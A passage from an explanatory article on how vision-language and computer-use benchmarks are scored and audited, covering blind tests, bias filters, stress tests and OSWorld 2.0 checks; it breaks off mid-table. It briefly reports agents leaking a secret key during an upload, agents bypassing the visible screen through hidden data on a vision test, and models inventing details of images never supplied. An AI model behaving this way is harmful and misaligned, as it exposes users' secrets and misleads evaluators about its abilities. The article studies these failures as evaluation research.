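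Any rule based on relative error penalizes the same misreading more heavily when the true value is small. On a chart with an axis from 0 to 100, reading 2 as 3 is a 50% error, while reading 90 as 94 falls within a 5% tolerance, although it is further off on the axis. A tolerance based on the length of the axis would treat small and large values more evenly. Scoring programs can also reject a correct number because of its format, such as "0.87" when the reference answer is "87%".

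### Boxes around objects

For grounding tasks, the model returns the coordinates of a box. The usual score is intersection over union, the area that the model's box $A$ shares with the reference box $B$, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union scores a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the reference box by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate ones score 0. Benchmarks such as RefCOCO commonly count a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5, which is fairly generous for large objects but strict for thin ones. If the reference box is 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of the same size can be 30 pixels too far to one side and still pass, with a score of 0.54. If a pen fills a box 100 pixels wide and 10 high, a predicted box of that size only 4 pixels too low scores 0.43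 and fails.

The rule can also credit a model that has not identified the correct object. Suppose the task is to find "the man on the left in the red shirt". He is 100 pixels wide, and another man, equally tall and 90 pixels wide, stands directly beside him. A box around both men scores 100/190, or 0.53, and passes. A higher threshold would reject this box, but also more boxes that are slightly loose around the correct man.

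As with letters, the program has to read the coordinates correctly. If a model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the program expects pixels, a perfect box can score 0. A problem like this probably caused the near-zero grounding scores of the Qwen2.5-generation models.

### Checking what an agent did to a computer

In screen-use tasks, an agent (a model that acts on a computer in steps) answers by changing the computer's state. *OSWorld*, an early benchmark of short desktop tasks, starts each task from a saved state of a virtual machine. At the end, a script inspects the machine and returns a score, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes. The agent may complete the task in any way.

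*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) applies this method to 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Scripts check the final state of each task on an average of 27 points, in no fixed order. Judge models assess what scripts cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, and their assessments account for 11.5% of the total score.

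A check of the final state misses errors in anything it does not examine. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, the request is for the shortest walking route, but a driving route would pass if the script checked only the places along the way. The XLANG team looked for such gaps by inspecting the checks by hand, running adversarial tests written by coding agents, and reading what strong agents had done. It also looked for scripts that rejected good work over harmless formatting differences. When a task had too many valid results to check, the team narrowed the instruction or dropped the task.

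A scoring rule can also miss damage that an agent does while working on a task. In one run, an agent uploaded a code project as asked, but the upload included a secret key that was in one of the project's files. The XLANG team uses separate safety checks for such side effects on some tasks.

How an agent completes a task also matters in a test of vision, though it may not matter to a user who only wants the job done. An agent that reads a value from an application's hidden data has not shown that it can read it from a screenshot, and the final state may look the same in both cases. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests to programs and file operations, and only part of the rest on the visible screen.

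### Full completion and partial credit

The original OSWorld marked each task as passed or failed. On long tasks, that puts an agent that did nothing level with one that missed only the last step, so *OSWorld 2.0* reports both full completion and partial credit. These results come from the same runs:

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
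| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Qwen 3.7-Plus could take only one action per step, while the other three models could take several. Under partial credit, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7, but the difference is too small to mean much. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed about three of the 108 tasks and still received more than a fifth of the available points.

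Claude Opus 4.8 got 20.6 of its 54.8 points from tasks it completed and the other 34.2 from the 79.4% of tasks it did not complete, on which it averaged about 43%. Partial credit helps a developer see progress on those unfinished tasks. But an expense claim with the wrong amount may be useless to the person who needs it filed, however many other fields are right. Some points may also be easy to earn. A designer can find these by scoring an agent that does nothing and one that only opens the right files.

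People can easily leave out the scoring rule when they quote results. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives that model 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% in June. The first figure is more than three times the second, but they were measured differently. The 72.6% is a partial score on a later release of the benchmark and covers only tasks that work without internet access. The 20.6% counts full completions across all 108 tasks. Even the 54.8% partial score from June is not a fair comparison, since the release and the set of tasks differ.

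OpenAI's own table allows a closer comparison because it uses the same release, tasks and partial scoring for both models. It lists 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, the Claude figure uses the official settings, whereas Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading for the results in its Fable 5.1 system card.

The judge model can also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses the June release and reports both full completion and partial credit, but its judge is qwen3.7-plus, the same model as its agent. The XLANG team used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing two OSWorld 2.0 scores therefore requires knowing the release, the tasks, the judge and the rule for credit. With an average partial score of 72.6%, an agent could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

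## Checking that the questions need the image

A scoring program can grade every answer accurately and still give a model credit for questions it could have answered without the image. To find those questions, a designer runs the benchmark again with the images removed. The result shows how much of the score the text alone could have produced, but not how the model reached its answers when it had the image.

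### Running a blind test

1. Run the model on the whole benchmark with the images and save every answer.
2. Remove each image, or every frame of each video, and leave the question, options and instructions unchanged.
3. Run the same model again with the same settings.
4. Match the two sets of answers question by question.
5. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.

Here is an invented result for 100 four-option questions:

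| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong with the image | 6 | 14 |

The model scores 80% with the images and 56% without them. The difference, 24 points, is the vision-blind gap. Matching the answers question by question shows that the model got 30 questions right only with the image and 6 right only without it. Those 6 may be lucky guesses, or questions where the model misread the image. The 50 questions in the first cell, which it got right both ways, are the ones to inspect for clues in the text.

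Refusals can change a blind score a great deal. Suppose another model declines to answer 40 of the 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Its blind score is 30% if refusals count as wrong and 50% if the designer leaves them out. If the model had guessed at random on those 40 questions, it would have scored about 40%. A developer could therefore lower a model's blind score by training it to refuse when the image is missing, without changing how it answers when the image is there.

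Models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer without the image. In the MMStar audit by Degtiarev and colleagues, the share of blind answers with no readable choice was 1.1% for Ristretto-3B, 20.5% for InternVL3-8B and 67.5% for gpt-5-nano.

Other models answer as if they could see the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, invented a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". When the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. Reusing the normal run's instructions in a blind run, where images are withheld, can therefore change how often a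 model refuses.

### Filtering questions with blind models

A blind filter like those used to build MMStar and MMMU-Pro removes only the questions that its own text-only models can answer, so it becomes outdated as models improve. Asadi and colleagues tested three newer models on MMMU-Pro without images, and the models still answered 44.6–49.6% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The newer models may know more, and they may also have been trained on the published questions.

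A designer also has to decide how often a blind model must succeed before a question is removed. For MMGist, Yuan and colleagues gave the text of 23,250 questions to five models from different companies and collected eight answers per question from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, the school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. They removed a yes-or-no question if the models' average accuracy on it was above 80%, and any other question if it was above 50%. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%.

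The filter averages over 40 answers so that one lucky guess doesn't get a question removed. If all 40 were independent random guesses among four options, more than half would be right on only about 2 questions in 10,000. But a model often repeats its guess. If each of the five models picked one option at random and kept to it, at least three would be right on about 10% of questions. The filter would remove those questions even though their text contained no clue to the answer.

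The thresholds also leave some shortcuts in place. A four-option question that blind models answer correctly 45% of the time stays in the benchmark, although random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues ran blind tests on four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) using six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological. VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level medical questions. The others were MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU.

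Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

These percentages come from dividing the blind score by the score with images. The invented model above scored 56% and 80%, so it kept 70%. But anyone can get 25% on four-option questions by guessing, with or without an image. Subtracting the chance rate $c$ from both scores gives

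$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c} = \frac{56-25}{80-25} \approx 0.56.$$

Without the image, the model kept about 56% of its above-chance accuracy. The gap between this figure and the simple ratio of the two scores is larger for weak models. A model that scores 40% with the image and 25% without it keeps 62.5% of its accuracy by the simple ratio, even though its score without the image is no better than chance. On yes-or-no questions such as those in VQA-RAD, a model that scores 70% with the image would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random.

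Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without the images on each of three benchmarks. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts, with a chance rate of 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the two five-option benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
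| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

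Text alone accounts for a large part of most of these scores, even after chance is subtracted. The exception is Gemini-3-Pro, which has the best score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest blind score. Its blind score may be low partly because it refused to answer some questions, and the counts do not separate refusals from errors.

The table also conflicts with a claim in *Mirage* that every model's blind score was larger than its gain from the images. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points.

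OpenAI's model also used high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes led to endless output. Asadi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on the datasets they checked.

### The wording of the test

In these tests, Asadi and colleagues left out the image without telling the model. Another common method is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. MicroVQA used this method to find and remove questions with language shortcuts.

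Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-5.1. The model scored lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when it was asked to guess than when the image was silently left out. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher with the image silently left out in 23, higher when asked to guess in 5, and the same in 2. If neither method tended to produce higher scores and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand comparisons.

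*Mirage* proposes that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the text, while a model that assumes an image is present also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. This may explain the lower score, but the added instruction told the model that the image was missing, asked it to guess and told it to write down its reason, all at once. Testing each part separately would show which one lowers the score. Whatever the cause, a designer who filters questions by asking models to guess may keep questions that the same models can answer when nobody mentions the missing image.

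Naming the benchmark in the prompt can also raise a model's score without images, as it did for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. All six prompts in the main experiment named the dataset, which probably raised the blind scores. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned patterns from each dataset, and perhaps some of its test questions, during training. A name can also help by indicating the field and difficulty of the questions. A designer could separate the two explanations by trying an invented name that gives the same information.

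### Removing every question a model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a fixed group of models:

1. Run every model in the group on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then also remove the questions it answers correctly.
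4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three models and skipped the third step. The scores below are with images, before and after the filter.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
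| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but it would have removed many questions because of lucky guesses alone. If three models guess at random, at least one is right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions. The removal rate is therefore a poor measure of how many questions have shortcuts.

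GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The new differences are small, about 5 questions on one benchmark and 10 on the other. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative, since it suggests that the lead depended on questions that models could answer without the image.

On MicroVQA, all three models fell to roughly the 20% expected from guessing. This could mean they use very little information from the microscope images. B-Clean removes the questions that a model guesses correctly from the text alone, so if the model makes the same guesses when it has the image, those guesses are all wrong on the remaining questions, and it can score below chance.

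But the filter also makes the benchmark harder in other ways. Questions on familiar subjects may be easier both to guess without the image and to answer with it, so removing the guessable questions would also remove some that are easy to answer from the image. Like other filters that keep the questions models fail, B-Clean raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. If 50 of MicroVQA's original answers were wrong and all 50 questions survived, they would make up 21% of the 240 that remained.

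Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of a model that was not used in the filtering. The filtering removed questions that the original models could answer without the image, but the new model's score would still include any remaining questions that it could answer that way.

### Why a correct blind answer does not prove that a model ignores images

A correct blind answer shows that the model could answer the question without the image, but not what it does when the image is there. For example, a model may know the usual height of a refrigerator and also be able to estimate the height of the one in a photograph. If that refrigerator has the usual height, both methods give the same answer. So *Mirage* does not claim that models never use images.

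A model's written reasoning cannot show whether it used the image either, because models describe images they never received in much the same way as real ones. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside the models instead. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They compared these with responses to questions on which the model had expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image.

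They then trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from the internal activations of two open models while these models had the image. For matched pairs of responses to reworded versions of the same question, a linear classifier given one response at a time was right 57–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, while one given the difference between the two responses was right 71–97% of the time. These figures are for the residual stream, the models' main stream of activations.

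The classifiers clearly detected something, but the labels don't show exactly what. A model that looks at the refrigerator and confirms its expectation will give the same answer, in similar words, as it would without the image, and so count as mirage-like. The classifiers may also have detected how willing the model was to answer without an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the label as a proxy for something they could not observe directly.

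### Testing MMStar for questions where the image adds nothing

In the MMStar audit, Degtiarev and colleagues also used blind runs to check whether the filter had worked. For each question, they compared how many of their three models answered correctly with the image and without it. The number was the same for 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), so the image brought no overall gain on those questions.

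Many of these 303 questions have no shortcut. All three models got 164 of them wrong both with and without the image, and all three got only 26 right both times. On the remaining 113, one or two models were right in each run, but not necessarily the same ones, so one model may have needed the image while another was right only without it.

Some ties will also occur by chance. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the real result with many shuffled versions of the same data. A small invented example with one model and four questions shows the idea:

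| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Without the image | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The two rows match on three of the four questions, or 75%. If we shuffle the bottom row, its one "right" is equally likely to land under any question. There are three matches if it lands under question 1 or 2, and one if it lands under question 3 or 4. The average is two matches, or 50%, so the observed rate is 25 points above chance. But half of all shuffles give three matches, so the excess isn't evidence of a real connection.

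The test on MMStar follows the same steps:

1. Keep the results with images in place.
2. Shuffle the blind results among the 1,500 questions, moving all three models' results together. This preserves each model's blind accuracy and the models' tendency to be right on the same questions.
3. Count the questions with equal averages.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.

On average, 17.0% of questions had equal averages after shuffling. The real figure of 20.2% was 3.2 points higher, which corresponds to about 48 questions. To judge whether this could be luck, Degtiarev and colleagues calculated

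$$p = \frac{g+1}{999+1},$$

where $g$ is the number of shuffles that produced at least 20.2%. None did, so $p$ is 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 shuffles.

The excess over chance was 6.6 points in mathematics and 7.5 in science and technology, while in coarse perception the share was 1.7 points below chance. Models may sometimes use knowledge in place of the image in the first two categories, but someone would have to examine the questions to confirm this. The overall excess was only 3.2 points, which suggests that MMStar's filter had removed most of the shortcuts these models could use.

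The result depends on which models are used. Leaving out one of the three changed the share of ties to between 25.5% and 34.4%, partly because two models can produce fewer different averages. The excess varied less, from 3.6 to 7.7 points, and was highest without gpt-5-nano.

Another problem is that two thirds of that model's blind answers were unreadable, so the test partly measures its willingness to answer. If a refusal counts as wrong, the image appears to help whenever the model refuses without it and answers correctly with it, even if the model could have answered from the text. If the model answers incorrectly with the image, a refusal without it looks like another tie.

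The method may not work for other formats. On HallusionBench, which has yes-or-no questions, the excess was 5.4 points. But when Degtiarev and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the image helped, the ranking matched the benchmark's own labels for image-dependent questions no better than chance.

### How the format changes a blind score

A model can get a perfect score without images when the options reveal the answer. Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 100% without images on a task that asked for the volume of a 3D object made of blocks. Each question had five options, and the model always chose the third, which was always correct. Always giving the same answer can also work on open questions. On a task that asked how many floors of an object were visible, three models answered "3" every time without images and were right 43% of the time.

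A designer should compare a model's blind score (its score without the image) with the score for the best constant answer as well as with random guessing. Shuffling the options would not help if they were volumes and the wrong ones were spread evenly above and below the right one, because a model could still choose the middle value.

Blind scores are usually much lower when models write their own answers. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each. Three were based on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Another model checked whether each response matched the reference answer.

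Six open models scored 1–9% without images on both the original and the new questions. With images, they got 40–69% of the original questions right. Singla and colleagues conclude that no sizable part of the benchmark can be answered from text alone.

This is encouraging, but the blind test covered only those six models and not the larger commercial ones, which may be able to answer more questions without the image. A model can also score low on a blind test because it refuses to answer, so the score is easier to interpret when the report gives the refusal rate.

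Writing questions from the image alone also created more work. These questions needed the image, but their answers were often unreliable. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers, compared with 12–22% for the other three types.

### Blurred, swapped and altered images

A model may refuse or change its approach when the image is removed, because the situation is unusual. Another way to test whether a model uses the image is to keep an image but change what it shows.

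A benchmark designer can blur an image in several steps and measure the model's accuracy at each one. If a question asks for a value on a chart and the model still answers correctly when the image is too blurred for anyone to read the numbers or judge the line's height, the answer probably comes from the question's text or from memory. The right amount of blur depends on the question. A person can tell that the sky is blue even in a very blurred photograph, so a correct answer to that question doesn't suggest a shortcut.

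The designer can also swap the image for one from another question. For "How many dogs are in the picture?", a photograph of four dogs might be replaced with one of two dogs. A model that uses the image should now answer "2", and one that still answers "4" may be repeating a memorised answer. The designer has to know the correct answer for each image, and the question has to make sense for both. Otherwise, the model may rightly object that the image does not match.

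**Altering.** The most direct test is to change only the detail that determines the answer. In the earlier chart question about Brazil's economy, the orange line peaks at 87. A designer could redraw it to peak at 62. A model that reads the chart should then answer 62, while one that has memorized the published chart will still answer 87. Edits to photographs need more care because they can leave visible traces or make the scene ambiguous.

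A benchmark that asks the same question about two versions of an image can score more strictly by giving credit only when both answers are correct. VQA v2 already included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. If the correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other, a model that always answers "yes" gets half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs on average. Like circular evaluation, the stricter rule also penalizes occasional slips.

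Altering the images can distinguish models that score the same in a blind test. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions about a set of charts correctly, and 56% without seeing the charts. The designer then alters the charts so that the correct answers change. One model scores 78%, while the other scores 35% and gives the old answer to most of the questions it gets wrong. The first model was reading the charts, even though it could often guess the original answers without them, while the second was relying largely on what it already knew.

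## Checking what a text-only model can learn from the benchmark

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. The same model may answer many more questions this way after training on similar ones. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about medical scans, reports blind multiple-choice scores at the 25% expected from guessing and concludes that its questions require the image. But those scores only show that the tested models had not learned to answer the questions without it.

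### Patterns in the answers

*ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, reports that "2" is the correct answer to 53% of the original benchmark's counting questions and that always answering "2" scores 62%. The extra nine points probably come from partial credit for close answers.

CV-Bench asks about counts, positions and distances in images. Its depth questions name two objects and ask which is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and that bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them. A model that learned to choose books and avoid bookcases would get nearly all of these questions right without seeing the image.

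Sizes can be just as predictable. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. A model that always answers "90" gets full marks even for a dishwasher that measures 94 cm. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so the average is a poor guess. Answering "72" for a light 128 cm long earns only 0.2.

Applying the same templates to similar rooms produces questions with much the same patterns, so a developer can teach a model those patterns without using the test questions.

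### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues argue that designers should look for these patterns before release by training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test has six steps:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions and answer options.
2. Split the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
3. Train a language model on the questions and official answers in four of the folds.
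4. Test it on the fifth fold, whose answers it has not seen.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been the test fold once.
6. Average the results and subtract the untrained model's average on the same questions.

For a multiple-choice question, the score $s(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the official option. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. With $s_0(x)$ for the untrained model's score and $N$ for the number of questions, the gain is

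$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[s(x_i)-s_0(x_i)\bigr].$$

Suppose the untrained model gives each object in a CV-Bench depth question a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives books 0.9. The score rises by 0.4 on the 60 questions where books are closer and falls by 0.4 on the other 4. The average gain over the 64 questions is 0.35, or 35 points.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. These are the average scores without images:

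| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

A blind test alone would not have shown the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to random guessing and almost the same as its 24.2 on MMStar. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

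MMMU has the opposite problem. GPT-4o could answer about half of its multiple-choice questions without the images, yet training on the other folds taught Qwen2-7B almost nothing. MMMU spans so many subjects that learning the answer to a chemistry question helps little with one on art history. A model that answers the questions blind mostly relies on knowledge it already had. Subtracting the untrained model's score removes the effect of that knowledge, and would also remove the benefit of any test questions leaked into the original training data, so a designer needs to measure blind accuracy as well as the gain from training.

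The near-zero result for MMMU depends partly on the scoring rule. If the model gets credit only when its most likely option is right, the gain is 5.4 points. CV-Bench's gain ranges from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs. A small gain shows only that this model learned little from the text, and a stronger model might learn more.

Random folds can also help the trained model in a way that no outside developer could benefit from. Two questions about the same video may be in different folds, so the order of objects in one answer can reveal part of the other. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

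A faster check uses a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, trained on features such as the object's category and its average size in the other folds. It runs in seconds and shows which features matter. On object-size questions it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers. Nearly all of its predictions came from the category's average size, so the designer knows what to fix.

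### Does a real model learn the same patterns?

An obvious objection to the stress test is that the text-only model trains on the benchmark's official answers, which a tested model should never see. It may therefore learn chance patterns in that test set that no model could learn from other data.

Brown and colleagues have evidence that a model can learn VSI-Bench's patterns from data outside the test set. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on template questions from other scenes, as described earlier, its blind score rose almost as much as its score with the video. The blind score reached 44.7, close to the 42.7 that Qwen2-7B reached after training on the test set's own answers. The two results are fairly comparable because LLaVA-Video-7B is built on a Qwen2 language model, although the scoring methods differ slightly.

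The objection still holds for benchmarks with no such training data. The designer could treat a large gain as a warning of a weakness, but it wouldn't show that developers could exploit it.

Results on other benchmarks offer another check, because real spatial skill should carry over. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that VLM-3R, a model fine-tuned on questions about 3D scenes, scored 80.5% on VSI-Bench's relative-direction questions but 30.9% on those in All-Angles Bench, which tests understanding across viewpoints. GPT-4o scored about 41% on both. The tasks differ, which may explain some of VLM-3R's drop, but a gap of nearly 50 points suggests that much of what it learned was specific to VSI-Bench's kind of question.

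### A text-only model that beat radiologists

*ReXVQA* (2025) is a medical benchmark with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

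On the held-out test, the text-only model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Asadi and colleagues attribute its success to hidden cues in the questions and patterns in the benchmark's structure.

The radiologists' results probably come from the ReXVQA study, in which three readers answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. They scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, an average of 70.9%. If the lead of more than 10% is in percentage points, the text-only model scored above 80%, higher than the best reader.

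This result suggests that if a VLM trained on similar questions matches radiologists on ReXVQA, its score alone is poor evidence that it can read X-rays. It doesn't mean that a model can diagnose a patient without an X-ray. The text-only model had practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind, an advantage that the radiologists and general-purpose models presumably lacked.

### Questions that reveal whether to answer

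Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer (abstains) when the image lacks the necessary information. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) checked whether the text alone reveals which questions are unanswerable. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the questions and options without the images, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. As in the stress test, they measured the classifier's accuracy on held-out folds. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

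| Benchmark | Text-only classifier | Always giving the more common label |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.17% | 52.7% |
| TUBench | 68.71% | 51.1% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.04% | 54.3% |
| VAD-R | 48.22% | 50.0% |

MM-UPD includes questions made unanswerable by removing answer options, and the classifier identified 99.84% of the labels in that subset. A model could learn to abstain on these questions without checking the image. But a high text-only score does not always mean the benchmark is flawed. If a question is unanswerable because its options make no sense, a person can see that without the image too.

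The results for UNK-VQA show no leak through the text, since the classifier did no better than always answering "unanswerable". Its highest accuracy on any part of UNK-VQA was 61.46%, which is exactly the share of unanswerable questions in that part.

He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid these cues. They trained a text-only classifier on candidate questions and kept those whose labels were hardest for it to predict, reducing 30,386 questions to 8,357. After further checks, 1,852 remained, half of them unanswerable. The low score in the table is encouraging, but the filter and the final test used the same underlying model, so a different model might still exploit cues.

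A text-only check also misses clues to the answer in the images. TUBench made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier given only the image correctly identified 99.67% of the answerability labels for those questions.

### Rewriting and rebalancing

When a question has a shortcut, the designer can rewrite it, change the mix of answers around it, or remove it. *ReVSI* does all three. Its designers added counting questions about single objects and about two categories combined, such as chairs and tables, so "2" is no longer the obvious guess. In the size questions, they dropped objects that barely vary, such as toilets and beds, and looked for unusual examples of others, such as refrigerators.

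Models fine-tuned on 3D data gained much less over their base models on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench. This would be expected if they had learned VSI-Bench's answer patterns. But ReVSI also has new object labels and includes only questions that can be answered from the frames the model receives. The fine-tuned models may also have learned systematic errors in the old labels, and the smaller gains do not distinguish between these causes.

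ReVSI also removed every frame that showed the objects to be counted, so the correct answer became zero. Fine-tuned models often still gave a nonzero count, which means they were not relying on the video alone.

Rewording a question can help when its wording contains clues to the answer. *SurgCheck* (2026) tests a fine-tuned VLM on questions about surgery, some rewritten to contain fewer cues. On one type of anatomy question, the model scored 20.3 on the rewritten versions with the image and 11.1 on the originals without the image, so it was making at least some use of the image. For questions about the surgeon's action or its target, *SurgCheck* concludes that the model could answer from cues in the wording without relying on the image.

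### Removing the most predictable questions

Rewriting takes work, and removal is easier to automate. Brown and colleagues call their method Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Run the stress test and give each remaining question its score $s(x)$, which shows how well the model predicted its answer without the image.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
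4. Return to step 1 unless the limit on removals has been reached.

The designer repeats the test because removing questions can create a new pattern. Suppose the answer to 53 of 100 counting questions is "2" and the answer to 25 is "3". If the designer removes 40 of the questions whose answer is "2", then "3" is correct for 25 of the remaining 60, or 42%.

The designer also needs to compare the result with random removal, because removing any questions will change the scores somewhat. The comparison shows whether it matters which questions are removed. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for VSI-Bench, using the vision-blind gap of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. The gap was 12.4 points on the full benchmark. It rose to 14.1 to 14.7 points after the pruning loop removed 54% of the questions, selecting them within each question type. When the same number of questions were removed at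 random, the gap was 12.2 to 12.4 points.

The loop did not work when it ranked all multiple-choice questions in one group and all numerical questions in another. The gap stayed at 12.4 after the loop removed 19.5% of the benchmark.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues got a larger effect by writing filters by hand for each question type, and they released the result as VSI-Bench-Debiased. One filter removes size questions when the object is close to the average for its category. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54.0%. These are LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions:

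| Benchmark and model | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
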